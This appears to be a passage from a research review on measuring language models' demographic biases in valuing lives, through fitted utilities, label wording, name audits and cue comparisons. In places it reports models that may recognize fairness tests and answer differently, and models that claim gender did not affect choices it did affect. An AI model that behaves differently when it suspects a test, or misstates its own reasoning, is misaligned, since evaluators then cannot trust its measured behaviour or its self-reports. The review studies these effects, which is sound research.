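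The other figures imply that an undocumented immigrant was worth between 40 and about 70 times as much as an illegal alien. The ratio must exceed 40 because illegal aliens ranked below native-born Americans. It cannot be much above 70 because an undocumented immigrant was worth about 7,000 ICE agents and an illegal alien more than 100. For GPT-5, the ratio was roughly 11. A legal immigrant was worth 33 ICE agents and an illegal alien three, and GPT-5 valued every immigrant group except illegal aliens about equally.

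These factors are as large as many of the gaps between groups of people, so at least for immigration, the fitted utilities depend heavily on wording. "Illegal alien" tends to appear in hostile or legal text and "undocumented immigrant" in sympathetic text, and a model that has learned these associations may rank the phrases accordingly. A label, like a name, can therefore affect the result separately from the group it refers to. If the researcher tried only one label per group, a match between label and name contrasts, as in the worked example, is weaker evidence of a group effect. For instance, "white people" might rank higher or lower than "people of European descent", and the difference would indicate roughly how much of the racial gap comes from wording.

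Arctotherium later extended the labels to sexuality, gender identity and political affiliation. Most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists. Political labels differ from the demographic ones because they describe what people believe. A model might rank political groups by how much it agrees with their beliefs, and that ranking would be little evidence of how it treats nationality or gender.

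### What question the model is answering

A model could read the question about terminal illness as a choice of whom to save, or as a comparison of two pieces of news from which it picks the one it prefers. Under the second reading, choosing one option does not mean that the people in the other die.

The critic who had tested GPT-4o mini suspected that models often adopt the second reading, and reran the main experiments from the published code with a reworded template. In the new version each option covers both groups. For example, the model chooses between a world where 600 Christians live and 500 Muslims die, and a world where 500 Muslims live and 600 Christians die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to 1:

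| Value of one life | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The groups ranked in the same order in both sets, but the gaps between them changed a lot in size. One Japanese life had matched 6.2 American lives and now matched 1.7. The rerun with the original wording also gave smaller gaps than the published results, with a Nigerian life worth about 12 American lives instead of 20.

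The rewording reduced δ/a in the formula exp(δ/a) from about 1.8 to 0.5 for Japan and the United States. It may have weakened the group effect, δ. It may also have increased a, the sensitivity to the number of lives, by drawing more attention to the numbers, since each option now states how many people die as well as how many live. The four exchange rates are consistent with either explanation, so they don't show that the group effect itself shrank by two-thirds.

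Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world implied by news, relative to an assumed baseline. He said that stating that the other group dies describes different states, so he would not expect the same utilities. He also argued that describing two groups of patients "who would otherwise die" already suggests a choice between them. The critic answered that the published analysis code appeared to load results from the version without that phrase.

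The first part of Mazeika's reply explains why the numbers moved, but it also limits what can be concluded from them. If the utilities describe reactions to news, they depend on what the news implies about the rest of the world. The critic's example was malaria, which is common in Nigeria, so a report that a Nigerian has recovered from it is good news. A report that an American has recovered also reveals that an American caught it, which might point to an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the first report while valuing the two lives equally. Mazeika objected that the actual experiment should not have this problem, because it used terminal illness, which exists everywhere. That is a fair defence of the template, but outcomes with named patients often specify a disease. If "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured of malaria" has a higher utility than the same sentence about Emily Clark, the difference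 may come from the model's guess about where each woman lives.

Mazeika also agreed that the models have no single utility function that holds across contexts. He said that letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", though he gave no figures in that discussion, and he compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people. This suggests that one-letter answers overstate the group effects in considered decisions, which matters for newer systems because they often reason at length before they decide. But reasoning may not reveal a model's true valuation, because it may also lead the model to identify the question as a test of fairness.

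The two also disagreed about errors in the fit. The critic noticed that it sometimes ranked a gift of $600,000 above one of $800,000, although models almost always choose the larger sum in direct comparisons. Mazeika attributed this to noise. The team asks about roughly 2n·log₂(n) pairs for n outcomes, and he estimated from memory that the resulting utilities have a 90% to 97% correlation with those fitted to every possible pair. That is accurate enough to rank very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, but two versions of a sentence that differ only in a name may be closer in utility than $600,000 and $800,000.

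### Adding a neutral option

A forced choice also prevents a model from answering that two lives are equally valuable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much this affects the ranking of countries. They gave GPT-4o every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and three times over, and had it rate its preference on two scales: a four-point scale with no midpoint and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the centre.

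On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely constructed for a particular question format and warn against treating them as stable properties of the model.

The result rules out the possibility that GPT-4o openly prefers some nationalities whenever it has the chance. However, complete indifference would not explain its scores on the four-point scale. If GPT-4o had no preference and just favoured the first country in each pair, reversing the pair would have cancelled the effect. Something about the countries must have influenced the forced answers, even if only as a tie-breaker.

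One would also expect neutral answers from a model that has learned to say that all lives are equal. The comparisons were transparent, and a harder test would combine the neutral option with unequal numbers. A model indifferent to nationality should save two Americans over one Japanese person, and two Japanese people over one American. If it chose "No preference" in only one direction, the neutral answer would be hiding an imbalance.

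Tests that use names would have the same ambiguity. GPT-4o might well answer "No preference" to a choice between curing Fatima Hassan and curing Emily Clark, and a researcher would not know whether the names had no effect or the model had recognized the test. Some of the decisions that motivate this research also have no neutral option. For example, a hospital with one kidney and two suitable patients has to choose one of them, so a tie-breaker decides who receives it.

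### The task around the question

Requests to a deployed model usually come as part of a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed pairwise choices inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script) and also posed them without a task. It tested five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let them reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing.

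Their 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions. They asked about every pair, which avoids the errors of adaptive sampling, and fitted a Thurstonian model separately for each task. The overall rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Human life was among the less stable domains. For the Chinese model Qwen3, the lowest correlation between any two tasks' rankings of the life outcomes was 0.42.

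The overall correlation can stay high despite such changes because most of the variation in utilities is between very different outcomes. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across a set, and a new task shifts each one independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the old and new utilities is then 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.96, even though the typical shift is as large as the group contrast in the worked example.

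To check robustness in the original study, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling, wording and option labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. The checks support the broad ranking of outcomes, but they could miss changes in the gaps between demographic groups.

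Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in the task with the highest rate as in the task with the lowest. This figure is not comparable with the ratios of lives above, because they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's, whereas the earlier studies calculated how many lives of one group match a life of another. A ratio of utilities can become very large when the denominator is near zero, which may explain why the factor exceeded 20 for a tenth of the pairs. The changes in rank are therefore better evidence that context matters for group labels.

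A companion experiment suggests that the bare question is not a neutral baseline. The five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Compared with its own average across tasks, every model favoured richer countries more when asked the bare question and poorer countries more when writing a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of the tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These judgements about countries do not show how the models value the people who live there, but they suggest that a name effect measured with a bare question could be larger, smaller or reversed when the same model is writing a news story about a patient.

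The study also qualifies Mazeika's point about reasoning. Its models reasoned before every choice, and their rankings still varied with the task, even if reasoning brings the exchange rates closer to equality. Khan and colleagues found a related effect in a hiring exercise, where requiring models to give a reason before each rating significantly changed their preferences between cover letters on three of six cultural dimensions.

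### Two roles that swap gender

An experiment can also include a group label as a detail in a question about something else, instead of asking the model to compare the lives of two groups. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, built a Chinese-language benchmark of this kind, the Realistic Value Decision Benchmark. In each scenario, two people propose decisions that put different values first, such as security or independence, and the model must support one of them.

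The benchmark contains 3,600 decisions from family life, education, work and citizenship. Liu and colleagues wrote each in five versions: both people without a stated gender, both men, both women, a man and a woman, and the same pair with the genders swapped. They showed every version with the proposals in both orders, which makes 36,000 questions for each of seven models.

They deliberately used explicit labels, arguing that names mix gender with ethnicity, language and culture, a concern they take from Gautam and colleagues. With pronouns, a model must work out whom each one refers to, and occupational stereotypes can influence that step. Labels avoid both problems but make gender conspicuous. The prompt made it more conspicuous by asking the model to state whether gender had affected its decision.

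The models changed which decision they supported in 6.37% of cases, averaged over all models and all pairs of versions. Of the ten comparisons, the rate was highest (8.12%) when the man and the woman swapped roles and lowest (5.01%) when two men became two women. Adding gender labels therefore had less effect than changing which proposal came from the woman.

When the swap changed a decision, the model usually supported the woman's proposal both times (69% to 99% of changed decisions, depending on the model). General sensitivity to wording cannot explain this imbalance, because random changes would favour the man's proposal equally often. Such sensitivity may still explain some of the changes in the less consistent models. For Llama 3.1 8B, 31% of the changes favoured the man. If those changes and an equal number favouring the woman were random, about 6 of the model's 9.7 percentage points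 of change would not reflect a gender preference.

By a second measure, the effect looks much smaller, with the models supporting the woman's proposal between 51.8% and 54.6% of the time across all the mixed-gender versions. This follows arithmetically from the first result, although Liu and colleagues present it as a weaker signal in the same direction. If a model supports the same decision before and after the swap, it supports the woman once and the man once, so only changed decisions can move the total away from 50%. For GPT-4o mini, 7.36% of decisions changed, with 84.9% of the changes favouring the woman and 15.1% the man. Multiplying 7.36% by the difference of 69.8 points gives 5.1 points, which matches the reported gap between 52.6% and 47.4% within rounding. The total effect is therefore small because few decisions changed, even though the changes were very consistent in direction.

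Decisions changed more often when the two values were close to each other in the psychological theory behind the benchmark (6.64% for the closest values, 5.92% for the most distant), as expected for near-ties. They also changed more often when the consequences were severe (6.79% against 5.95%). The models' overall rankings of the values stayed almost the same across the five versions, so a researcher who looked only at those rankings would have missed most of the gender effect. Similarly, the high correlations between tasks hid changes in the ranking of lives.

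The models' own explanations were little help. In every case where swapping the genders changed the decision, GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reported at least once that gender had no influence. The two Llama models did so in only 5% and 7% of those cases, mostly because they labelled the influence as indirect. Asking a model whether a patient's name affected its choice would probably be just as unreliable.

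The question about gender may have suppressed part of the effect. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-Max only for its decision, the share of decisions that changed after a swap rose from 5.60% to 7.38%. This is consistent with attention to gender making answers more guarded, but they ran the check on only one model, and the shorter output could have had other effects.

These results apply only partly to fitted utilities. The woman in a scenario proposes a decision, while Fatima Hassan benefits from an outcome. A model might support a woman's proposal because it associates women with greater prudence, but that association would not be a reason to choose her to be cured first. The closest parallel is in the structure of the choice, where each option belongs to a different person and the label moves from one to the other while everything else stays fixed. Swapping names in the same way would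 show whether the model's preference follows the named person or the outcome.

### The price of an hour

The results of experiments on the value of time differ from those on lives and proposals, which might suggest that models generally favour the groups that people expect to face discrimination. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had five models decide whether a user should accept money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They changed only the user's country, covering all 193 members of the United Nations, and offered sums from $1 to $25. They then used the answers to estimate the amount at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting.

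The average price was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. All five models set the highest price for Europe, and four set the lowest for Africa. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the steepest gap, with $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa. Some models' estimates were sensitive to wording. Mistral Large 3, for instance, gave every country the maximum of $25 under one of the three prompts.

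Average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models may be estimating what an hour of work earns in each country, a standard way for economists to value time. A dollar also buys more in a poor country. The lower prices could therefore be reasonable predictions of what users would accept and need not imply that a model cares less about Africans. He and colleagues take no position on which prices would be fair.

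This is weaker evidence about outcomes than the experiments on lives, because the country belongs to the user and the model is acting on that person's behalf. It still suggests that a group effect should not be treated as a fixed bonus or penalty. GPT-4o's exchange rates placed a Nigerian life far above an American one, whereas these models mostly valued an African's hour below a European's. The studies used different models, but both patterns could come from an assumption that people in poorer countries have less, which may lead a model to treat saving them as more urgent and their time as worth less.

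A name that suggests a nationality could lead a model to make the same assumption. The name might then raise the utility of "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured" and lower the utility of "Fatima Hassan, 40, is spared an hour's wait." If a researcher averaged the two changes, the name would appear to have no effect.

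## Experiments that change only the name

Researchers run name audits to see how a model responds when it has to infer a person's group. They show the model copies of a text that differ only in a person's name, and compare what it gives or recommends for each name. Labour economists developed the method by sending employers matched job applications under different names.

In the notation introduced earlier, two names can differ in G, S, Q and I. The vividness effect V cancels because both people have a name. Name audits can therefore show how a model responds to different names, but not how the value it places on an outcome changes when an anonymous patient is given a name.

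### Estimates and selections

*What's in a Name? Auditing Large Language Models for Race and Gender Bias* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), an early large audit, found that GPT-4's advice disadvantaged women and Black people. The prompts asked for advice involving a named person, such as how much to offer for a bicycle they were selling. The study combined 42 prompt templates with 40 names and asked each question 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers. For bicycles and cars, GPT-4 suggested lower opening offers when the seller had a Black name rather than a White one, or a woman's name rather than a man's. Results were worst overall for Black women's names. The one consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 favoured athletes with Black names.

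Salinas and colleagues also varied how much information they gave GPT-4. The barest prompts contained little beyond the item and the name. Others added a description, such as the make and year of a car, and the fullest also gave a relevant number, such as the car's estimated market value. Including the number made the offers virtually identical across names. A description alone had mixed effects. For houses, it created a racial gap that was absent with the barest prompts, and some answers contained the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

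That assumption suggests the numbers worked because GPT-4 had been using the name to infer a price, and a stated price made this unnecessary. The remedy carries over only partly to fitted utilities. A book value of $500 nearly determines what to offer for a bicycle, but no number comes that close to determining whether Fatima Hassan or Emily Clark should be cured. Stating that each would gain 30 healthy years would replace one inference from the name, but the model could still make others.

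The audit also gave every Black name the surname Washington and every White name the surname Becker. The racial gap it measured therefore includes any difference in how GPT-4 responds to those two surnames, however many first names the audit used.

Later audits of hiring decisions mostly found gaps in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models scored candidates with female names 0.162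 points higher on average. *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a review by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), describes the largest gaps, from an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points once the prompts included realistic context.

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from 2023, and Salinas and colleagues found the older pattern in GPT-4o, released in 2024. The type of question probably matters too. When asked about a price or salary, a model estimates something about a world in which women and Black Americans earn less on average, while in a hiring decision it chooses whom to favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) notes that Nghiem and colleagues found both patterns in the same two models, which chose candidates with female names more often but assigned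 them lower salaries.

Utilities are fitted to a model's choices, so the hiring results, which also come from choices, are the better guide to how names might affect them. Choices and estimates are not fully separate, though, because a model can base a choice on an estimate, such as how many years a patient has left to live.

### Aid appeals rated, ranked and funded

Lukk suspected that much of the disagreement between audits came from their formats, and built a benchmark to test this. It contains 600 first-person requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 texts by hand, using more than a million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and combined each with four racial groups and two genders. Only the claimant's name signals the group, and Lukk chose names that people perceive as similarly competent and hardworking. Fourteen models processed the appeals in three tasks:

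- Rate: give a single appeal a funding priority from 1 to 5.
- Rank: put two, four or five appeals in order of priority.
- Allocate: divide $10,000 among the same sets of appeals.

When models rated appeals one at a time, they scored minority claimants slightly higher than White claimants, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. When models ranked appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White claimants. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions below, a difference that could be chance, and there was no effect for Black claimants. The reversal is therefore clearest for Asian claimants, but both estimates behind it are small and their confidence intervals only just exclude zero.

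For ranking and allocation, Lukk built both transparent and disguised comparisons. In a transparent comparison of race, four people send the same appeal word for word under different names. In a disguised one, each person also describes a different situation. Every group appears equally often with every situation across the whole set, so differences between situations cancel out. The two kinds of comparison gave very different allocations:

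| Result of the allocation task | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits by the median model, race | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits by the median model, gender | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap between racial groups | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap between women and men | $25 | $102 |

The main exception was xAI's Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the transparent comparisons involving race. An equal share is $2,500 in the race comparisons and $5,000 in the gender comparisons, so even the gaps in the disguised comparisons are only about 5% of a claimant's share for race and 2% for gender.

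Part of the increase may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap without regard to its direction, so the average is above zero even when there is no bias. If every model's gap were pure chance with a standard error of $100, the average would be about $80. Chance variation can raise the average in disguised comparisons, but not when models split equally. A placebo that sorted claimants from a single group into arbitrary categories would show how large a gap chance produces, but the benchmark does not include one.

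The stated cause of need mattered much more than the name. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had led to it. That second group received $691 more than claimants with a stigmatized cause, such as heavy drinking. Claimants with a stigmatized cause received $795 more if they had started to address it, although this average would be about $590 without Grok 4.20. These differences were four to seven times the disguised racial gap and had the same direction in all three tasks.

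Because valuations are sensitive to causes, a name could also affect them by changing the probability a model assigns to each cause. "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured," for example, does not give the cause of her illness. If a name raised the probability of a self-inflicted cause by 25 percentage points, the $469 difference implies an effect of about $117, close to the entire racial gap.

### Why models split the money equally

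Lukk considers three explanations for the equal splits:

- Test detection: the model recognizes an audit and gives the socially desirable answer.
- Resemblance: the prompt looks like the bias tests in the model's training data, and the model has learned to answer such prompts even-handedly, whether or not it infers their purpose.
- Impartiality: equal treatment is simply correct when appeals differ only in something irrelevant to need.

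Equal splits were rare (3% for the median model) when otherwise identical appeals differed in the cause of need. Lukk takes this as a sign that equal splitting is specific to protected attributes. But this is weak evidence against impartiality, because many people would consider the cause relevant. The disguised gaps are stronger evidence, since a consistently impartial model would ignore the name there too.

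A non-demographic detail that is clearly irrelevant makes a better control. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models rank applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, with ties allowed. The models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the names signalled different races or the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Impartial models would do the same, but when asked what the requests were for, these models described both kinds of set as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the other two explanations remain possible.

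A model that must choose between curing Fatima Hassan and curing Emily Clark cannot answer with an equal split, and what we should expect it to do instead depends on which of the three explanations is correct.

An impartial model has no reason to prefer either woman, so its choice should depend on the order or the letter of the options. It should choose each woman 50% of the time, averaged over both orders. Replacing the names with two hobbies should give the same result, and in disguised comparisons the name should not affect the choice.

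If the model detects that it is being tested, the result depends on which answer it treats as safe. It might always answer "A", which would again average out to 50%, or it might favour the woman from the more disadvantaged group. In either case, its choices should change when the comparison is harder to recognize, so utilities fitted to transparent pairs would predict choices in disguised pairs poorly.

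If the results split because some prompts resemble familiar bias tests more than others, the wording matters most. Two one-line outcomes may not resemble such a test enough to trigger the learned response, so a name effect could appear even in an obvious comparison. If they do trigger it, the model may refuse to choose or call the outcomes equal, which breaks the format.

An even split in transparent pairs is therefore compatible with all three explanations. A consistent departure from 50% would count against impartiality but would not distinguish between the other two explanations.

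Lukk's ranking task is close to a forced choice because its instructions did not allow ties. Models still gave tied ranks in 6.8% of the transparent racial comparisons and 0.06% of the disguised ones, so they usually put identical appeals in a strict order. Vohra and Ravikiran decided against forcing an order because they expected only position to systematically influence forced answers.

Names also seem to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran calculated from Lukk's data that Asian claimants ranked 0.050 positions below White ones in transparent comparisons and 0.075 below in disguised ones. Position bias alone cannot explain the 0.050 gap, because each group appeared equally often in each position, but chance could. All five small models favoured women's names in Bhetwal and colleagues' sentence-fitting task, though some of the sentences invited gender stereotypes. Khan and colleagues, who used explicit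 labels instead of names, similarly found differences between countries on a scale without a neutral option.

Disguising the comparisons increased the Asian penalty in the rankings by half, but it more than tripled the racial gap in dollars. If the 0.050 is real, forcing an order reveals much of what equal splits hide in transparent comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forcing an order may also create part of the penalty. When they allowed ties, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, but their estimates for loans and medical triage were less precise. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, which was about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger.

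The null result in disguised comparisons is hard to attribute to guarded answers. When asked an open question about the purpose of these requests, the models described only 2% of them as fairness tests. When the question was multiple-choice, the figure rose to 70%, but it was also 74% for placebo sets with no demographic contrast, so the options probably suggested the answer.

### Forced choices between named people

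In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose the better of two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then chose again with the names swapped. They picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. A model that chose the same CV both times picked the woman once and the man once, so those pairs don't move the total away from 50%. The share of pairs in which models picked the woman both times was therefore 13.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they picked the man both times.

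The gap was negligible when the models scored each CV alone, so direct comparison seems to amplify the effect of the name. This matters for fitted utilities because they rest entirely on comparisons. However, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant advantage for women in their rankings of job applications. They used newer models, allowed ties and asked for numbers only, whereas Rozado's models wrote long explanations of their choices. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

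The second experiment is closer to a choice between outcomes. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) had 20 models read documents about two people and decide which of them should receive a benefit such as an organ transplant, asylum or a mortgage. When names were the only demographic cue, the models chose women 54.1% of the time and chose people from four ethnic groups at roughly equal rates.

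Rozado also ran a version that stated each person's gender. The preference for women was statistically significant in every scenario except organ transplants and medical triage, the two most similar to curing a patient. When the selected person would suffer, for example by losing a job or a home, the models chose men only 51.3% of the time. If the models favoured women for benefits because they gave more weight to women's welfare, they should have spared women from harm about as strongly. The imbalance suggests that they judged women to be better candidates, which would not necessarily raise the fitted utility of a woman's recovery.

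### The same names in another script

Most of these audits used English prompts and names in Latin letters. *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) varied both the prompt language and the script of the names. It combined first names and surnames from nine ethnic groups into 45,000 full names. GPT-4o mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 predicted each person's score in a mathematics competition and rated the person's authenticity. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and the Chinese and Thai prompts gave the names either in Latin letters or in the local script.

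For GPT-4o mini, the script the names were written in changed the ranking of the groups in mathematics. In Thai prompts, people with Chinese names ranked first when their names were in Latin letters and sixth when the same names were in Thai script. The rankings from the three Latin-script conditions had an average correlation of 0.94 with each other, and those from the two local-script conditions correlated at 0.97, but the average correlation between the two sets was only 0.66. The language of the prompt therefore made little difference when the names were in Latin letters. DeepSeek-V3's mathematics rankings hardly changed, with Chinese names first in every condition.

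Authenticity rankings were less stable in both models. GPT-4o mini ranked Thai names last in English but first when both the prompt and the names were in Thai script.

Writing a name in another script doesn't change the person's group, so a fixed effect for each group cannot explain these results. The script may change what the model associates with a name, or the model may be less reliable at recognizing where some names come from when they are written in Thai letters. Ranks also don't show how far apart the groups' scores are. If the scores are close together, a small change could move a group from sixth place to first.

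Predicted scores and character ratings do not show how a model values people, but they suggest that any fit using named patients would need to check whether a name's effect depends on the script it is written in. For example, the effect of the name Fatima Hassan could differ when a prompt gives it in Arabic script. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, but those translations do not provide this check because their comparisons of groups used explicit labels.

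### From name audits to fitted utilities

Ranking aid appeals is similar to choosing between outcomes because the named person would benefit, the model compares several people at once, and only the name indicates a person's demographic group. Lukk's disguised comparisons also resemble ordinary pairs from an outcome set, since the people differ in more than their names, but Lukk never compares a medical request with a request for rent.

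The Thurstonian formula can roughly convert these effects into differences in fitted utility. With a noise scale of 1, choosing women 56.9% of the time corresponds to a difference of 0.17, and 54.1% corresponds to 0.10.

The ranking result takes one more step. Suppose that in sets of four, only the Asian claimant is treated differently, and let q be the probability that any given rival ranks above that claimant. Each of the three rivals who does so pushes the Asian claimant down one place, so the expected ranks are

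Asian claimant: 1 + 3q

White claimant: 1 + (1 − q) + ½ + ½ = 3 − q

The difference is 4q − 2. Setting it equal to 0.067 gives q = 0.517, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.04.

With a slope of a = 0.5, a gap of 0.17 gives an exchange rate of 1.4 and a gap of 0.04 gives 1.1. Both are far below the factor of ten that separated Japanese and American lives in the original study of GPT-4o. With a slope of 0.1, however, a gap of 0.17 would give a rate of nearly 6.

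These conversions probably understate the gaps because they treat differences between CVs or appeals as noise. Fitting utilities would assign those differences to the outcomes' utilities instead, leaving less noise and making the same name effect larger relative to it.

Lukk also asks a different question, about funding priority, which invites the models to judge need and merit. In disguised comparisons of causes, the median model gave claimants with an outside cause $165 more than those with a self-inflicted one. The difference rose to $381 when Lukk told the models to consider who most deserved support. A question about which state of the world a model prefers may emphasize merit less, which would weaken any name effect that depends on assumptions about merit.

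The length of the descriptions could have the opposite effect. Lukk's appeals are typically 120 to 200 words long, while "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured" has five words, two of which are her name. The model has to infer almost everything else about her, and in the audit by Salinas and colleagues, the bicycle and car questions with the least information produced the widest gaps between names.

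## Experiments that compare names with other demographic cues

The label and name experiments mostly used different models and tasks, so comparing their results does not show whether the two cues measure the same group effect. Testing this requires asking the same model the same questions and changing only how the prompt conveys the group.

A name may have a smaller effect than a label if the model fails to recognize the group from the name. The effect may instead be larger if the label prompts a guarded answer, like the equal splits in Lukk's transparent comparisons.

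### Four ways to signal who the user is

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. One user asks whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, and signalled the user's group in four ways:

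- Name: a memory note gives the user's first name, drawn from one of three published lists.
- Label: the note states the group, as in "a Black male".
- Dialect: the request is in African American Vernacular English, in a translation that a native speaker checked.
- Conversation history: an earlier chat between a real member of the group and a chatbot precedes the request.

For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across requests. The shifts from the three name lists correlated at about 0.99, although the lists have few names in common. The correlation was 0.84 between names and labels, and only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

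The agreement between name lists is weak evidence that names measure a group effect reliably, because the shifts from Black names and from White names also correlated at about 0.99. Most of the variation in what a name changed was therefore the same whichever group it signalled. Correlations also miss any change that is equal for every request. If Black names lowered every recommended salary by $1,000 more than White names did, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly.

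Comparing average outcomes directly avoids this problem. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender gaps, also in eight of the nine. With this many requests, even tiny gaps can be statistically significant, so some of the reversals may have little practical importance.

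An audit that used only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Results from names rarely differed from the majority, probably in part because three of the seven sets of cues for race came from name lists and so helped determine the majority.

The gaps between Black and White names were mostly close to zero, probably because the models seldom connected the names with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer, it guessed Black for 99.3% of the prompts with a Black label and for 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a Black name, depending on the list of names. Llama's figures for Black names were lower still, and OLMo guessed White for almost every user identified only by a name.

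If a model recognizes the groups in a share p of cases and otherwise treats both names alike, a contrast of 0.30 in fitted utility between labels would become 0.30 × p between names. Across GPT-5.2's range, that is between 0.03 and 0.11. The guesses are an imperfect measure of p, because a name could influence an answer without changing the guess from "Unknown" to "Black". Still, the model's guess predicted its advice in seven of the nine combinations, and in those seven the guess had a larger effect than the race the researchers had meant to signal.

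A cue can also affect a model's outputs when the model doesn't identify the demographic group. OLMo never predicted Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in OLMo than in the other two models, so OLMo must have been responding to the wording itself. For names, the equivalent would be an effect of class, familiarity or the particular name, which the terms S and Q represent.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also found that cues can correlate strongly and still lead to different conclusions. It tested six cues on seven models, with tasks that included giving advice, checking medical claims and judging who was at fault in a personal dispute. Four of the cues placed a name or a label in either the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) or the user's message. The other two were conversation histories, written by people or by language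 models.

Answers under any two cues had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.96. But labels in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons, while names in the system prompt did so in one. At the study's 1% significance level, one in 24 is not far above what chance would produce. The comparisons pool all seven models, however, so opposite effects of names in different models could have cancelled out.

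The study suggests that a model treats a volunteered label as a request for a tailored answer. Someone who writes "I am a woman" before asking a question may want that taken into account. This explanation does not apply to the patient in an outcome such as "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured", who is not asking for anything. The patient also has no dialect or conversation history. The finding most likely to apply to outcomes is that models recognize groups less reliably from names than from labels, since this depends on what a model knows about names. However, a full name in a very short outcome is probably a clearer signal than a first name in a memory note.

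### Replacing nationalities with names

In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) compared first names with stated nationalities as cues about people described in a text. They took the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, and replaced each of 68 nationalities with one of ten typical first names. In one question, an estate agent is selling the homes of an Indian family and an Iraqi family, and the model has to say which home is hard to sell because it smells. In the new version, the homes belong to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. Nothing in either version indicates which home smells, so the correct answer to both is "Unknown".

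All six models showed less stereotyping with names. The bias score is zero when wrong answers follow the stereotype no more often than they go against it. It fell by 53% to 86% across the models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.035 to 0.006, and that of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku fell from 0.290 to 0.091.

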